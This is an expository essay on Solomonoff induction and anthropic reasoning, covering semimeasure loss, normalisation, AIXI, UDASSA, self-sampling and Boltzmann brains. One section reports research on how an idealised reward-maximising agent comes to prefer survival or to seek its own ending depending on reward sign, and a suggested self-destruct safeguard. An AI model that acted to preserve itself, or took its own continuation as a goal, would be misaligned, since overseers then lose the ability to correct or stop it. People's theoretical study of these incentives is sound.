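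The result for a single morning looks reasonable, but the same rule gives only an even chance that the sun will keep rising for another 5,000 years, and no chance that it will rise for ever, however long the record. This is because Laplace spread the weight evenly over a continuous range of biases, which gave the exact value "always rises" a prior of zero. M gives that hypothesis a positive weight because it has a short program, so a long run of sunrises can make it nearly certain.

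### Scenarios that change nothing one observes

The named date will eventually arrive and settle the matter, but some hypotheses are never tested this way. Suppose one program computes all the stars whose light will ever reach Earth, and another computes the same stars plus one too far away for its light ever to arrive. Both programs output the same observations, so the ratio of their weights never changes, and moving weight from one to the other would not change any prediction.

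In this case, the weight need not be small. A simple set of laws might fill a vast space with stars, and a program could need extra bits to leave out the ones beyond the horizon. The hypothesis that these unseen stars exist would then have more weight than the hypothesis that they don't, and a reasoner might be 99% sure of it without expecting ever to see one.

The data never distinguish between such hypotheses, so any opinion about them comes from the prior, and therefore from the choice of machine. Here, a reasoner has good reason to trust M's predictions but much less reason to trust the 99%.

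### Rare outcomes of a probable hypothesis

A scenario can also be unlikely even when the hypothesis that allows it is almost certainly true. Suppose an urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and someone draws 1,000 balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. Every sequence has the same probability, about 1 in 10^301, but only one is all black, while about 10^300 have 500 balls of each colour. The probability of drawing between 450 and 550 black balls is more than 99%.

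If the reasoner is 99% sure that the urn is as described, this hypothesis adds 0.99 × 10^-301 to the expectation of 1,000 black balls. More evidence for the hypothesis can barely raise this figure, because the small factor is the probability of the outcome under that hypothesis. Most of the expectation of such a run comes from other hypotheses, such as that the urn holds only black balls. A person who draws 1,000 black balls should therefore suspect that the urn is not as described.

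### Changes at simply described times

In the sunrise example, the cost of the hypothesis came partly from naming the date, and some dates are cheaper to name than others. Write a 1 for each observation of the usual kind and a 0 for the first exception. Hutter shows that after n ones in a row, the probability of a 0 is

M(0 | n ones) ≈ 2^−K(n),

up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n.

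The prior probability of n ones followed by a zero is within a constant factor of 2^−K(n). It is at least a constant times 2^−K(n) because a program for this sequence only has to specify n and add a few fixed instructions. For the upper bound, the first zero can occur only once, so the probabilities for different values of n add up to no more than 1. A computer can also approximate each probability from below, and no list of numbers with both properties can exceed 2^−K(n) by more than a constant factor.

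For most numbers close to a million, K(n) is between about 20 and 29 bits, ignoring constants. The chance of a change is then between one in a million and one in several hundred million. But if 1,000,000 takes ten fewer bits to describe than 982,093, the reasoner should consider a change about a thousand times more likely after exactly 1,000,000 observations than after 982,093. These peaks never disappear completely. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, the chance of a wrong prediction falls more slowly than any computable series with a finite sum, because some times are simple to describe.

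Hutter admits that this looks odd and might please prophets of doom, but does not find it absurd. Engineers expected software failures on 1 January 2000 because of the way computers stored dates. The number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two, and the number of petals on some flowers is a Fibonacci number. Since the probabilities for all n have a finite sum, only a few peaks can be high. Hutter advises being more prepared on such days, but still not expecting a surprise.

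His further point, that people rarely know n, seems the stronger defence. Nobody knows how many times the sun has risen or how many ravens ornithologists have seen. A reasoner who is unsure of the count has to average over many possible values of n, which removes the sharp peaks and leaves a low, fairly smooth expectation of change.

### A million quantum coin flips

One contributor to the online discussion *Born rule or universal prior?* argued that M gives the wrong answer for random data. Quantum mechanics predicts measurement results by the Born rule, which gives heads and tails a probability of one half each on every independent flip of a fair quantum coin. A million flips will therefore almost certainly produce a string with no description much shorter than itself. But M favours strings with short descriptions, so it seems to predict a pattern.

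*Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* makes the problem more acute with the case of an observer who has seen a million flips with no pattern. Any program that fits them must contain about a million bits to reproduce the record, so this length doesn't favor one continuation over another. A program that continues with 1,000 heads needs only a few more instructions, whereas one that continues with 1,000 patternless flips needs about 1,000 more bits. So it seems that the observer should expect heads.

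The mistake in the argument is to compare one patterned continuation with one patternless continuation. The string of 1,000 heads is far more probable under M than any particular patternless string. But there are nearly 2^1,000 patternless strings, and the copying program, with its three-bit code, can output any of them.

Suppose that "copy the input for a million flips, then print only heads" needs 30 more bits than "copy the input for ever". Both hypotheses give the first million flips a probability of 2^−1,000,000, so this factor cancels and leaves only the 30 extra bits, most of which specify the moment of the switch. The observer should therefore give a chance of about one in a billion to the next 1,000 flips all being heads because of a switch. The Born rule gives about 1 in 10^301. M gives the pattern a far higher probability than the Born rule does, but the observer still should not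 expect to see it. The total chance of any pattern beginning at that moment is not much higher, because each such hypothesis also has to specify the moment.

The person who posed the puzzle eventually agreed that the argument failed, and explained that they had pictured M as a mixture of programs that each print one endless string. Such programs don't keep reading random input, so that mixture doesn't include the fair coin.

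Dominance alone answers only part of the puzzle. It guarantees that M gives the whole record, however long, at least 1/8 of the probability that the Born rule gives it. So someone who bets on every flip at even odds, dividing all their money between heads and tails according to M, will always have at least an eighth of their starting money. This answers an objection in *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* that experiments should reveal the constant factor between M and the Born rule. The factor limits how much a user of M can lose in total, and experimenters can't find it in the flips because it isn't a bias in them.

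But a factor of 1/8 would also allow an observer to put seven eighths of the expectation on patterns. One participant hoped that a theorem of Chernov and colleagues would rule this out for someone who had already seen a million flips, then withdrew the suggestion because its bound was no better than the one before the first flip. Comparing the posteriors does rule it out, because it shows how little weight the switching hypotheses have. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* reports a general theorem that, with probability 1, the probabilities M gives to all future events, however far ahead, converge on the true ones. This covers events such as "the next million flips have a short description". Like Solomonoff's bound, the theorem gives no time by which the probabilities will be close to the true ones.

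The same participant had a different answer to the suggestion that a patternless record would be evidence against M. Someone who moves from M towards the fair coin must already have given the fair coin some separate weight. Their real prior was a mixture of M and the fair coin, and such a mixture is also a universal prior. The patternless flips only moved weight between hypotheses already in the mixture.

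Some numbers are far too large to write out in digits but have very short definitions. After exactly such a number of fair coin flips, a short description would specify the moment of a switch, so M would give an unusually high probability to a pattern starting there. This is the same effect as the peaks at simply described times, and the finite sum limits it in the same way.

Another participant asked what would happen if hypotheses could use the word "now". "The coin is fair until now and lands only heads from now on" describes a different sequence after each flip, so keeping the same short wording doesn't keep its probability from falling. If each of these sequences had even a billionth of the total weight, the first two billion would together have twice the total.

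## Weight on the possibility that observations stop

Some of the weight in the Solomonoff prior M never reaches a next observation. A program can print the record so far, x, and then halt, or go on calculating for ever without printing anything more. Its weight counts towards M(x), the total for all programs whose output begins with x, but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). Such programs exist for every record, as Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, point out, so

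M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x).

For example, a program might print x, then test one number after another until it finds one with a certain property, and only then print a 1. If no number has the property, the program never prints again.

Mathematicians call a function with this kind of shortfall a *semimeasure* and the missing weight the *semimeasure loss*. Suppose M(x) is 0.10. Programs that print a 0 next contribute 0.06, programs that print a 1 contribute 0.03, and programs that print nothing more contribute the remaining 0.01. Dividing by 0.10 gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

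The 10% is weight on something no one can observe happening to them. A person who sees a screen go blank is still observing something, which could be recorded as a run of zeros, but if the observations themselves stop, there are no further bits to record that they stopped.

### How much weight goes missing

When the data have a computable source, the weight on stopping can be large only a limited number of times. If a 100-bit program prints the true record forever, M gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, so stopping can have half or more of the weight at most 100 times.

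Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sources, which he summarises in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*. If a distribution with a k-bit code generates the data, the expected sum of the stopping probabilities over all steps is at most k × ln 2. For a 100-bit code the limit is 69.3, so the expected number of steps with a stopping probability of 1% or more is below about 6,900, even in an endless record.

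Lattimore and colleagues show that the loss can be almost total on other records. Their procedure starts with an empty record and runs all programs in parallel, which gives steadily improving lower limits on M. Whenever the limit for one possible next bit exceeds 2^−100, the procedure adds the *other* bit to the record. Each addition excludes at least 2^−100 of weight, so the additions must end at some record z, after which neither bit has a weight above 2^−100. A short program can carry out this procedure, printing z and then searching for ever. If the program has 50 bits, M(z) is at least 2^−50. The chance of any further bit is then at most 2^−49, or about one in 560 trillion.

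### Solomonoff's normalisation

Bayesians can object that a reasoner who gives the only two possible bits probabilities of 60% and 30% is open to a certain loss. Suppose the reasoner sells one ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the next bit is 0, and another for 30 cents that pays a dollar if it is 1. If one of the bits must come, the reasoner collects 90 cents and pays out a dollar. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls this the semi-measure problem and mentions two possible solutions. One is to rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The other is to treat M as an ordinary probability distribution over finite as well as endless strings. The loss is then no longer certain, because neither ticket pays if the string ends.

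Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, rescales them at every step. The empty record gets a probability of 1, and after that

M_norm(x0) = M_norm(x) × M(x0) / (M(x0) + M(x1)),

with the matching formula for x1. In the example, the next bit is 0 with probability 0.06/0.09, or 2/3, and 1 with probability 1/3. These would also be the fair ticket prices if the seller refunded both buyers whenever no bit arrived. They are the anticipated measures of the two bits, since anticipated measure is a share of the weight on there being a next observation at all.

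Other rules are possible, such as dividing the missing weight equally between the two bits, which would give 65% and 35%. Solomonoff chose his formula because it makes the normalised prior as large as possible relative to the raw one for every record, which lowers the bound on total prediction error. His formula also preserves the two-to-one odds among programs that do print another bit.

A more drastic rule would remove every program whose output ever ends. Suppose that, of the 0.06 on programs that print a 0 next, 0.04 is on programs that stop printing later, while all the programs that print a 1 next continue forever. Removing the programs that stop leaves 0.02 against 0.03, so the probability of a 0 drops from 67% to 40%. But 40% is right only for someone who knows that the observations will never end. A program that prints one more bit and then halts still provides a next observation,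 so it should count in predicting that observation.

Normalising makes the prior harder to compute. A computer can approximate M from below, with estimates that only go up. Suppose its estimates are 0.06 for x0 and 0.03 for x1. A program that has been silent for a billion steps then prints a 1, which raises the second estimate to 0.04. The normalised probability of a 0 falls from 67% to 60%. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, prove that the normalised prior is only *limit computable*, meaning that an algorithm's estimates eventually approach the right value, but they can move in either direction and nobody can tell how close they are.

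This is no extra disadvantage to a forecaster, because the predictions of the raw M are ratios and are also only limit computable. Removing every program with finite output makes the result harder to compute. Leike and Hutter prove that, on some universal machines, no algorithm's estimates converge to it. Running a program for a finite time can show that it has printed its next bit, but not that it will keep printing for ever.

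But normalisation can improve predictions. Lattimore and colleagues consider records in which every second bit copies the bit before it and the other bits can be anything, even a sequence that no program could produce. The normalised prior's probability for the copied bits tends to 1 on every such record. The raw prior's probability for them does not tend to 1 on some of these records, because too much weight stays on the possibility that the record stops. Even then, its probability for the wrong bit tends to zero.

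### Stopping as death

The missing weight has a more literal interpretation in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a version of the universal prior to choose actions. At each step, AIXI acts and then receives a *percept*, consisting of an observation and a numerical reward. It chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, usually discounting later rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the failure of a percept to arrive, since the agent can then take no further actions. On this reading, the 10% in the example is the agent's probability of dying at the next step.

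This definition does not explicitly assign death a value, but it implies one. Martin and colleagues compare an environment that can stop sending percepts with one that instead moves the agent into a permanent "death state", where it receives the same percept and a reward of zero at every step. They prove that any way of acting has the same expected reward in both environments. An agent that maximises reward therefore treats the end of its observations as worth zero.

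This makes the choice of reward scale matter. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally makes no difference to which action is best, but here it can. An agent that can either earn 0.4 on its last step or die immediately and get zero prefers to stay alive. After the subtraction, staying alive earns −0.6 while death still earns zero, so the agent prefers to die. An explicit death state whose reward shifted along with the others would restore the original preference. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are negative. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an AI system would destroy itself on becoming capable enough to be dangerous, but acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a risk.

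The agent's belief in its own mortality weakens as it survives. If two hypotheses start with equal weight and predict the same percepts, except that one includes a 10% risk of death at every step, each new percept multiplies the weight of the risky hypothesis by 0.9 relative to the safe one. After 50 steps, the risky hypothesis has only about 0.5% of the combined weight. No observation can raise the relative weight of the risky hypothesis, because the only event that favours it is the agent's death, which the agent cannot observe.

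If 1,000 agents start in the risky environment, about five are still alive after 50 steps, and all five are almost certain that they were never in danger. They are wrong, but this is not a defect in Bayes's rule. If another 1,000 agents start in the safe environment, all of them survive, so about 0.5% of all the survivors are in the risky environment, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there.

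Martin and colleagues prove that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero as it keeps surviving. The result only describes the limit, and an agent that faces a constant 10% risk of death at each step will almost certainly die long before it approaches that limit.

The theorem covers only the actions the agent takes. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is like jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps. It becomes sure that it will go on living, but it receives no evidence about whether the jump is deadly, so the ratio between the weights of the hypothesis that it would die and the hypothesis that it would survive never changes.

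On the death reading, prior weight and expectation differ because one possible outcome is not an experience. A person with a 10% chance of dying before the next observation has a good reason to write a will. But there is no experience for them to anticipate in that 10%, and their odds for the next bit should still be two to one in favour of 0.

### Stopping as ignorance

However, the loss in M is an odd measure of the risk of death. A hypothesis can describe an agent's destruction without any loss of weight if the agent's broken sensors send zeros for ever. Conversely, a short program can stop producing output after exactly a million bits, whether or not anything dangerous happens at that point. Wyeth, in *AIXI with general utility functions*, considers the interpretation of this loss as death insufficiently justified. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial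 Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to treat such a program as a model that has stopped making predictions about a world that continues.

They use *imprecise probability*, which represents a reasoner's beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In the example, the probability of a 0 is at least 60% and the probability of a 1 is at least 30%, which leaves 10% to assign. The set contains a distribution for every way of assigning that 10%, so the probability of a 0 ranges from 60% to 70%.

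The 10% then belongs to the next bit, rather than to a scenario that the reasoner cannot experience. The programs don't determine how to divide it between the bit's two values, so the reasoner's expectation is a range, which includes Solomonoff's 2/3.

A decision usually needs a single number. The *Choquet integral* gives one, the expected value under the least favourable distribution in the set. If a bet pays $10 when the next bit is 0 and $4 when it is 1, the reasoner is sure of $4 and has at least a 60% chance of $6 more, so the integral is 4 + 0.6 × 6, or $7.60. Assigning all of the missing 10% to the bit that pays less gives the same result. The table compares the Choquet integral with the values from the death reading and from normalisation for three bets on a single bit.

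| Payment if 0 | Payment if 1 | Death reading, with death worth zero | Choquet integral | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.67 |
| $10 | $4 | $7.20 | $7.60 | $8.00 |
| −$4 | −$10 | −$5.40 | −$6.40 | −$6.00 |

The death reading and the Choquet integral agree on the first bet because its worst payment is zero. Wyeth and Hutter prove that they also agree on AIXI's total reward over any length of time, provided that no reward is negative and zero is a possible reward. The worst way for a history to continue is then an endless run of zero rewards, which is worth the same as death. AIXI's standard formula for expected reward is therefore a special case of the Choquet integral, and someone can use it without believing that the missing weight represents a chance of death.

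If zero is not a possible reward, the two readings can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can choose a safe action that gives a reward of 1 or a perilous one that gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction first. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^−t. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. On the death reading, always taking the perilous action is worth 2/3, so the agent should choose the safe action. But the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The Choquet value of always taking the perilous action is therefore 4/3, and the agent should take it.

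With negative rewards, as in the last row of the table, the worst continuation is worse than death, so the match fails again. The Choquet integral also can't represent every attitude to death. When a history ends, the integral always assigns it the value of its worst possible continuation, but a person might consider death better than that, or worse than any way of staying alive.

The Choquet integral lets a computer approximate values from below for a broad class of non-negative utility functions, which is not always possible if one assigns separate utilities to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter note, however, that existing methods for approximating AIXI require only limit computability, so this advantage does not directly help those methods.

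They also concede that treating the missing weight as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. A reasoner who accepts the range from 60% to 70% could just as well look for a principled way to choose a point within it, as Solomonoff tried to do with his normalisation.

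## From the weight of a world to the chance of being an observer in it

The Solomonoff prior M assigns weight to strings of observations, not to worlds. A program for a universe might start from a few laws and calculate the position of every particle at every moment. Its output would include what one person sees, along with far more that nobody sees. To print only that person's observations, the program needs further instructions to locate the person and extract what they observe.

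These further instructions are a *locator*. If the code for the world takes w bits and the locator takes l bits, they form a single program of w + l bits, with a weight of 2^−(w + l). The same experiences can occur in many worlds, and more than once in the same world, so the weight of an experience x is a sum:

m(x) = Σ 2^−(w + l), over all pairs of a world and a locator that produce x.

The preference for short programs therefore applies to a person's place in the world as well as to its laws, as Matolcsi points out in *Probabilities are not the right concept*.

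### Three worlds

Suppose world A takes 300 bits to describe, and locating a certain observer in it takes another 100 bits. World B takes 290 bits to describe, but locating the observer with the same experiences there takes another 140 bits. World C takes 200 bits to describe and contains only thin gas.

| World | Bits for the world | Bits for the locator | Weight of the world, relative to A | Weight of the experience, relative to A |
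|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 290 | 140 | 1,024 | About one billionth |
| C | 200 | No observer | About 10^30 | 0 |

B has about a thousand times A's prior weight because its description is ten bits shorter. But the whole program for the experience is 400 bits long in A and 430 in B, so the experience has about a billion (2^30) times more weight in A. If these are the only candidates, a person with this experience should be almost certain of being in A, and should expect to see whatever the observer in A sees next.

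Bayes's rule gives the same result. The likelihood of the experience is the weight of its locator, which is 2^−100 in A and 2^−140 in B. The likelihoods favour A by 40 bits and the prior favours B by 10, so the posterior favours A by 30 bits.

If B contained about a billion observers with these experiences, each with a separate 140-bit locator, the two worlds would contribute equally. With more such observers, B would contribute more than the other world, but an experience can never have more weight in B than B itself has. This is because no locator is the beginning of another, so the weights of all the locators in a world add up to at most 1.

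C has far more prior weight than A and B together, but it has no anticipated measure, because it contains no experiences to anticipate. A longer program could run C, ignore the result, and then run A with its locator, but the experiences it printed would be those of someone in A. If exactly one of the three worlds exists, C is by far the most probable before any evidence, but having any experience rules it out. C's weight therefore drops out before the first observation, whereas the weight on programs that stop printing drops out between one observation and the next.

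### The origins of UDASSA

In January 1998, Wei Dai invited people to join a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. One topic in his announcement (Dai, 1998) was whether, before observing anything about the universe, one should expect it to have many observers. That June, in *possibilities for I and Q*, Dai (1998) suggested representing each instant of an observer's experience as a finite binary string and weighting that string by the universal prior. He did not regard the resulting probabilities of "I will observe X" as testable predictions, because a person has only present experience and memory to go on.

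Hal Finney named the proposal in *UD + ASSA* (2005). UD is the universal distribution, the Solomonoff prior applied to any pattern of information. ASSA is the *absolute self-selection assumption*, that one should think of one's present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments. In the combined theory, UDASSA, a moment with more weight is more likely to be drawn. Paul Christiano arrived at the same idea in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011) and later added a note that it was exactly Dai's.

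Finney suspected that most of the weight of experiences like ours comes from two-part programs, which first create a universe and then select an observer in it. A program without a universe would have to contain all the information in the experience, whereas the laws of physics and the instructions for finding the observer can both be short.

The theory needs to count the length of the locator. A very short program can list every binary string in turn, so a record of every possible experience appears somewhere in its output. If each experience received the program's whole weight, this trivial world would outweigh all other explanations, and a reasoner would have no grounds for expecting one experience over another. But specifying where a typical million-bit record appears in the list takes about a million bits.

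*Problems with the Universal Distribution*, a post on Dai's list, gives the rule in another form, also based on one of his proposals. The weight of an experience in a universe is the universe's weight times the fraction of its resources that the observer uses. The two versions agree if a locator is an address in space and time. Halving a region 100 times leaves 2^−100 of it, and recording which half to keep each time takes 100 bits.

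Nick Bostrom, in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations* (1999), asked how to define such a fraction if both the universe and the number of observers are infinite. Dai argued in the same exchange that nobody can be equally likely to be any of infinitely many observers, because equal probabilities would add up to infinity if they were positive, or to zero if they were zero, instead of one.

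Locators give unequal weights that add up to a finite total. One standard code for whole numbers uses 1 bit for the number 1, 3 bits for 2 and 3, 5 bits for the numbers from 4 to 7, and so on. In an endless row of people, the first person then has half the weight, the next two share a quarter, the next four share an eighth, and the total is 1. This finite total is the best reason to take UDASSA seriously, and the one its critics most readily accept. Another reason is that UDASSA adds up programs instead of people, so nobody has to decide whether a borderline case contains one observer or two.

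### Two kinds of probability

In *0th Person and 1st Person Logic*, Adele Lopez separates statements about worlds from statements about experiences. She imagines a world with three robots, each with a sensor for red light. Some sensors detect red and others do not. A robot could know every fact about this world and still not know whether "my sensor sees red" is true, because it might not know which robot it is.

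In Lopez's *0th person* logic, a statement corresponds to a set of worlds. It is true or false in a given world, and everyone in that world should agree on which. In *1st person* logic, a statement corresponds to a set of experiences. It is "here" or "absent" for the reasoner who considers it, and another reasoner can correctly reach a different verdict. Lopez argues that because there are two kinds of statement, there are also two kinds of probability.

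"Someone has these experiences" is a statement about worlds. It is true in both A and B, so learning it eliminates C and leaves B a thousand times more probable than A. "I have these experiences" is a statement of the other kind, and under the locator rule, learning it makes A a billion times more probable than B. A reasoner who treats the second statement like the first will favor B over A and so expect the wrong future.

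Lopez tentatively applies the distinction to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, how probable is heads? Some philosophers answer 1/2 because the coin is fair, and others answer 1/3 because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. Lopez suggests that 1/2 is the probability of a fact about the world, that the coin landed heads, and 1/3 is the probability of an experience, going on to see heads. One commenter objected that the two awakenings after tails both happen, so they are not the mutually exclusive outcomes that probability theory requires.

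Copying makes it harder to say what a person should expect to experience *next*. Dai gave Lopez a puzzle in which you are copied at time 1, and the original sees the letter O while the copy sees C. At time 2, the copy is copied again, and the three people see OO, CO and CC. Lopez split the probability equally at each copying, which gives 1/2 for OO and 1/4 each for CO and CC.

Dai then varied the timing and number of copies. If both copies are made at time 1, the same method gives 1/3 for each of the three endings. If 999 copies are made at time 1 and all but one are deleted after seeing C, the probability of OO falls to one in a thousand. Someone who expected OO to be unpleasant would therefore pay to have hundreds of copies made and destroyed, even though the same three people would exist at the end. Dai added that every other approach he knew of also had problems.

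UDASSA does not solve this puzzle, because it assigns weights to moments without specifying which later moment continues which earlier one. A locator that follows one person through time needs one bit at each copying to specify whom to follow, which gives Lopez's original answer. If three locators of equal length each point directly to a different one of the final moments, each moment gets 1/3.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

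Two older rules also convert probabilities of worlds into probabilities of experiences. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, as Olle Häggström explains in *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022), one starts with an ordinary prior over worlds and then updates on one's own situation as if randomly sampled from the relevant observers. The *self-indication assumption* adds that one's existence is evidence for worlds with more observers.

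Let P(W) be the prior of a world, N its number of relevant observers, and n the number of them who have the reasoner's experiences. After the update, the weight of the world is proportional to

- P(W) × n/N under self-sampling alone,
- P(W) × n if one adds self-indication,
- P(W) × Σ 2^−l under UDASSA, with the sum over the locators of the n matching observers.

Bostrom's thought experiment of the presumptuous philosopher shows how much the probabilities given by self-indication and self-sampling can differ. Physicists have two equally simple theories, and the second implies a trillion times as many observers as the first. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because self-indication already makes the second a trillion times more probable. Under self-sampling, the theories remain equally probable if the same fraction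 of observers in each has the philosopher's experiences.

UDASSA's result depends on the locators. The table shows the simplest case, in which one person has the philosopher's experiences under the first theory and a trillion people do under the second.

| What the locator contains | Total for the first theory | Total for the second theory | Odds in favour of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 100-bit address in either world | 2^−100 | 10^12 × 2^−100 | A trillion to 1 |
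| An even choice among all the copies in the world | 1 | 10^12 × 10^−12 = 1 | Even |
| A number in the code that starts with 1 bit for the number 1 | 1/2 | Almost 1 | 2 to 1 |

Each row has its supporters. *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* gives an argument that a trillion times as many copies make a world only a few times more likely. *Solomonoff Induction and Sleeping Beauty* defends the opposite view, that Solomonoff's method agrees with self-indication. Even the first row holds only if the extra people fit into a universe of the same size. If they need a universe a trillion times larger, each address takes about 40 more bits, which makes the odds even again.

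The same ambiguity affects the Sleeping Beauty problem. Issa Rice's wiki entry *UDASSA* gives heads a probability of 1/3 if all three awakenings take the same number of bits to locate, but 1/2 if one bit specifies how the coin landed and only tails needs a second bit, for the day. Rice does not know which description is right, though he thinks the absolute self-selection assumption behaves more like the self-indication assumption than its name suggests.

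Dai came up with UDASSA and later moved away from it, as he recalls in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In one example, a mad scientist has uploaded a person's mind to a computer and throws a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 duplicates of the person. Without knowing whether there are duplicates, the person must guess whether the die landed on 0, and a correct guess wins money for their family outside. If every copy gets equal weight, the chance of a 0 is 91%, because the ten possible results contain 100 people in total and 91 of them are in the result where the die lands on 0. But all the duplicates reason identically, so a person who guesses 0 wins the money in only one throw out of ten.

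A commenter on the same post replied that Solomonoff induction would keep the probability at 10%, because specifying one of the clones takes extra bits. This is right if locators divide a fixed weight among the clones, as in the table's second row, but not if each clone's address is as short as the address of a person without duplicates. Dai, in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), still thought the theory, though flawed, could be a step toward a more general account of rationality.

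Perhaps nothing can settle which rule is right. Emily Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that when credences about which observer one is do not depend on any uncertainty about the world, no way of assigning them is rationally compelling, including treating all the candidates equally. Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related point in *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures*. If a hypothesis implies that 90% of observers have three eyes but that we have two, our chance of having three eyes under that hypothesis is zero. The number of observers of each kind determines what we should expect only if we add an assumption about where we are among them.

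### People who are easy to find

UDASSA gives more weight to some people than to others with exactly the same experiences. Suppose an experimenter copies a person and puts the two behind doors numbered 1 and 2. If the locator is the door number in the code above, door 1 takes 1 bit and door 2 takes 3 bits. Each person should therefore be 80% sure of being behind door 1. A bet that wins $20 behind door 1 and loses $60 behind door 2 seems worth $4. But both people accept it, and together they lose $40 every time.

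With a million doors, the person behind the first has about 275 billion times the weight of the person behind the last. Other locators have similar effects. Someone beside a unique landmark may be easier to specify than someone in an ordinary street. Rice notes that a person's weight could even change during a walk in the park, as they move toward or away from the origin of the coordinates, without any change in how real they feel.

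Defenders can reply that an infinite world requires unequal weights somewhere, and that the actual differences may be small when there are only a few people. That would make the bet less absurd, but it would also make the theory less able to avoid the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. If the first trillion people have nearly equal weights, a world with a trillion copies gets nearly a trillion times as much weight as an equally simple world with one.

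Another reply, in LessWrong's *UDASSA*, is that the theory can differ from any other sampling rule only by a factor that depends on the other rule's complexity. "Choose evenly among the people behind the doors" is itself a possible locator. If it takes ten bits to specify, each person has at least a thousandth of the weight that an even choice would give. In the case of the million doors, this reduces the first person's advantage from 275 billion to about 500 million, so the limit on unfairness can still be very high.

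### The language of locators

The advantage also depends on the language used to write the locators. If ten identical people stand in a row, a language that counts from the left gives the first person 64 times the weight of the tenth, and a language that counts from the right reverses the ratio. The choice of machine causes the same problem for laws of nature, but observations can eventually correct a bad choice there. They can't correct the choice of language for locators, because all ten people observe the same things.

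Dai made a similar complaint about a rival theory. Jacques Mallah, in *Re: hypotheses of everything; measure* (1998), had proposed counting the conscious computations that each program carries out in the long run, and Dai objected that the answer would be very sensitive to the type of computer. UDASSA is less sensitive because changing the machine can change an experience's total weight only by a bounded factor. But a factor of 64 is enough to change who each person in the row should expect to be.

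One response is that nobody knows the shortest locator for anyone, so a person in the row has no reason to think locators are shorter at either end and can give each position a probability of one tenth. This is sensible, but the equal probabilities come from ordinary indifference, not from the universal prior. The response also doesn't help with the presumptuous philosopher's two theories, where it is unclear what being neutral would mean, or with an endless row, where equal probabilities are impossible.

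For this reason, someone can accept M as an ideal of prediction and still doubt that it helps much in working out who or where they are. A doctor's rough estimate with Bayes's rule is a simplified version of the ideal calculation, whereas a guess at the shortest locator is not, and people can easily guess one that supports a conclusion they already liked.

### Does the shortest program contain a world?

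The arithmetic for A and B also assumes that the shortest programs for an experience have separate parts for the world and the locator. Finney's argument gives some reason to think that these programs run a world and read off an observer's experiences, but it does not show that they use separate code for the two tasks. A program might save space by using the same bits for both. For example, it could treat the first 100 bits of A's description as an address in A. A short instruction to reuse those bits would then be enough to locate an observer who happened to be at that address. If the instruction were ten bits long, that observer would have 2^90 times the weight of one with an ordinary 100-bit address.

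It is also unclear why a short locator would find a person at all. Instructions to read the state of one particle seem simpler than instructions to find an observer and copy what they see. Finney acknowledged that his theory seemed to imply that one might be a table, or the number 3, and proposed in *Summary of UDASSA* to consider only objects similar to us in nature and complexity. Conditioning on one's actual experiences has much the same effect, since it removes every program that prints anything else, but it does not explain why one has experiences of this kind. Self-sampling and self-indication do not explain it either, because both take as given that one is an observer.

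M adds up all the programs that print the experience, whether or not they have two parts. Assuming that they have two parts can mislead us when we divide that total between worlds. If some shorter program produces the same experience without running A or B, A still outweighs B a billionfold, but that ratio no longer determines what the observer should expect to see next.

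## Boltzmann brains and simulated observers

A world can contain many exact copies of a person, most of which are about to have very different experiences from the original. If every copy counts equally, the person should expect one of those different experiences. In cosmology, the copies are *Boltzmann brains*, observers that form through random fluctuations of matter and have false but coherent memories. Computer simulations raise a similar problem, except that someone creates the copies on purpose.

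### Counting Boltzmann brains

In some models of the universe, matter fluctuates at random forever, or for an extremely long time. Almost all the fluctuations are tiny, but given enough time, some will form a working human brain with memories of a life that never happened. Most of these brains fall apart immediately, so they have no future experiences to anticipate, but a few last long enough to notice that something is badly wrong.

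In *Law without law*, Müller (2017) imagines a universe with one ordinary person, Bob, who remembers a rich life on a planet. The universe also contains about 10^90 fluctuations that exactly copy Bob's brain. Let x be all the information in Bob's brain, including unconscious memories. Bob next acquires bits z, which record an ordinary moment on the planet, while the copies acquire bits y, which record disorder. Given x, simple counting therefore makes y about 10^90 times as probable as z.

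Bob can't settle the matter by consulting his memories, because the copies have the same ones, but he could wait for new experiences. If each new bit a copy receives is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its chance of matching the next 300 bits on the planet is one in 2^300, or about one in 2 × 10^90. On average, fewer than one of the copies would still share Bob's experiences after 300 bits. Waiting doesn't help in a universe that lasts forever, because it also contains endless fluctuations that match Bob as he is after those 300 bits.

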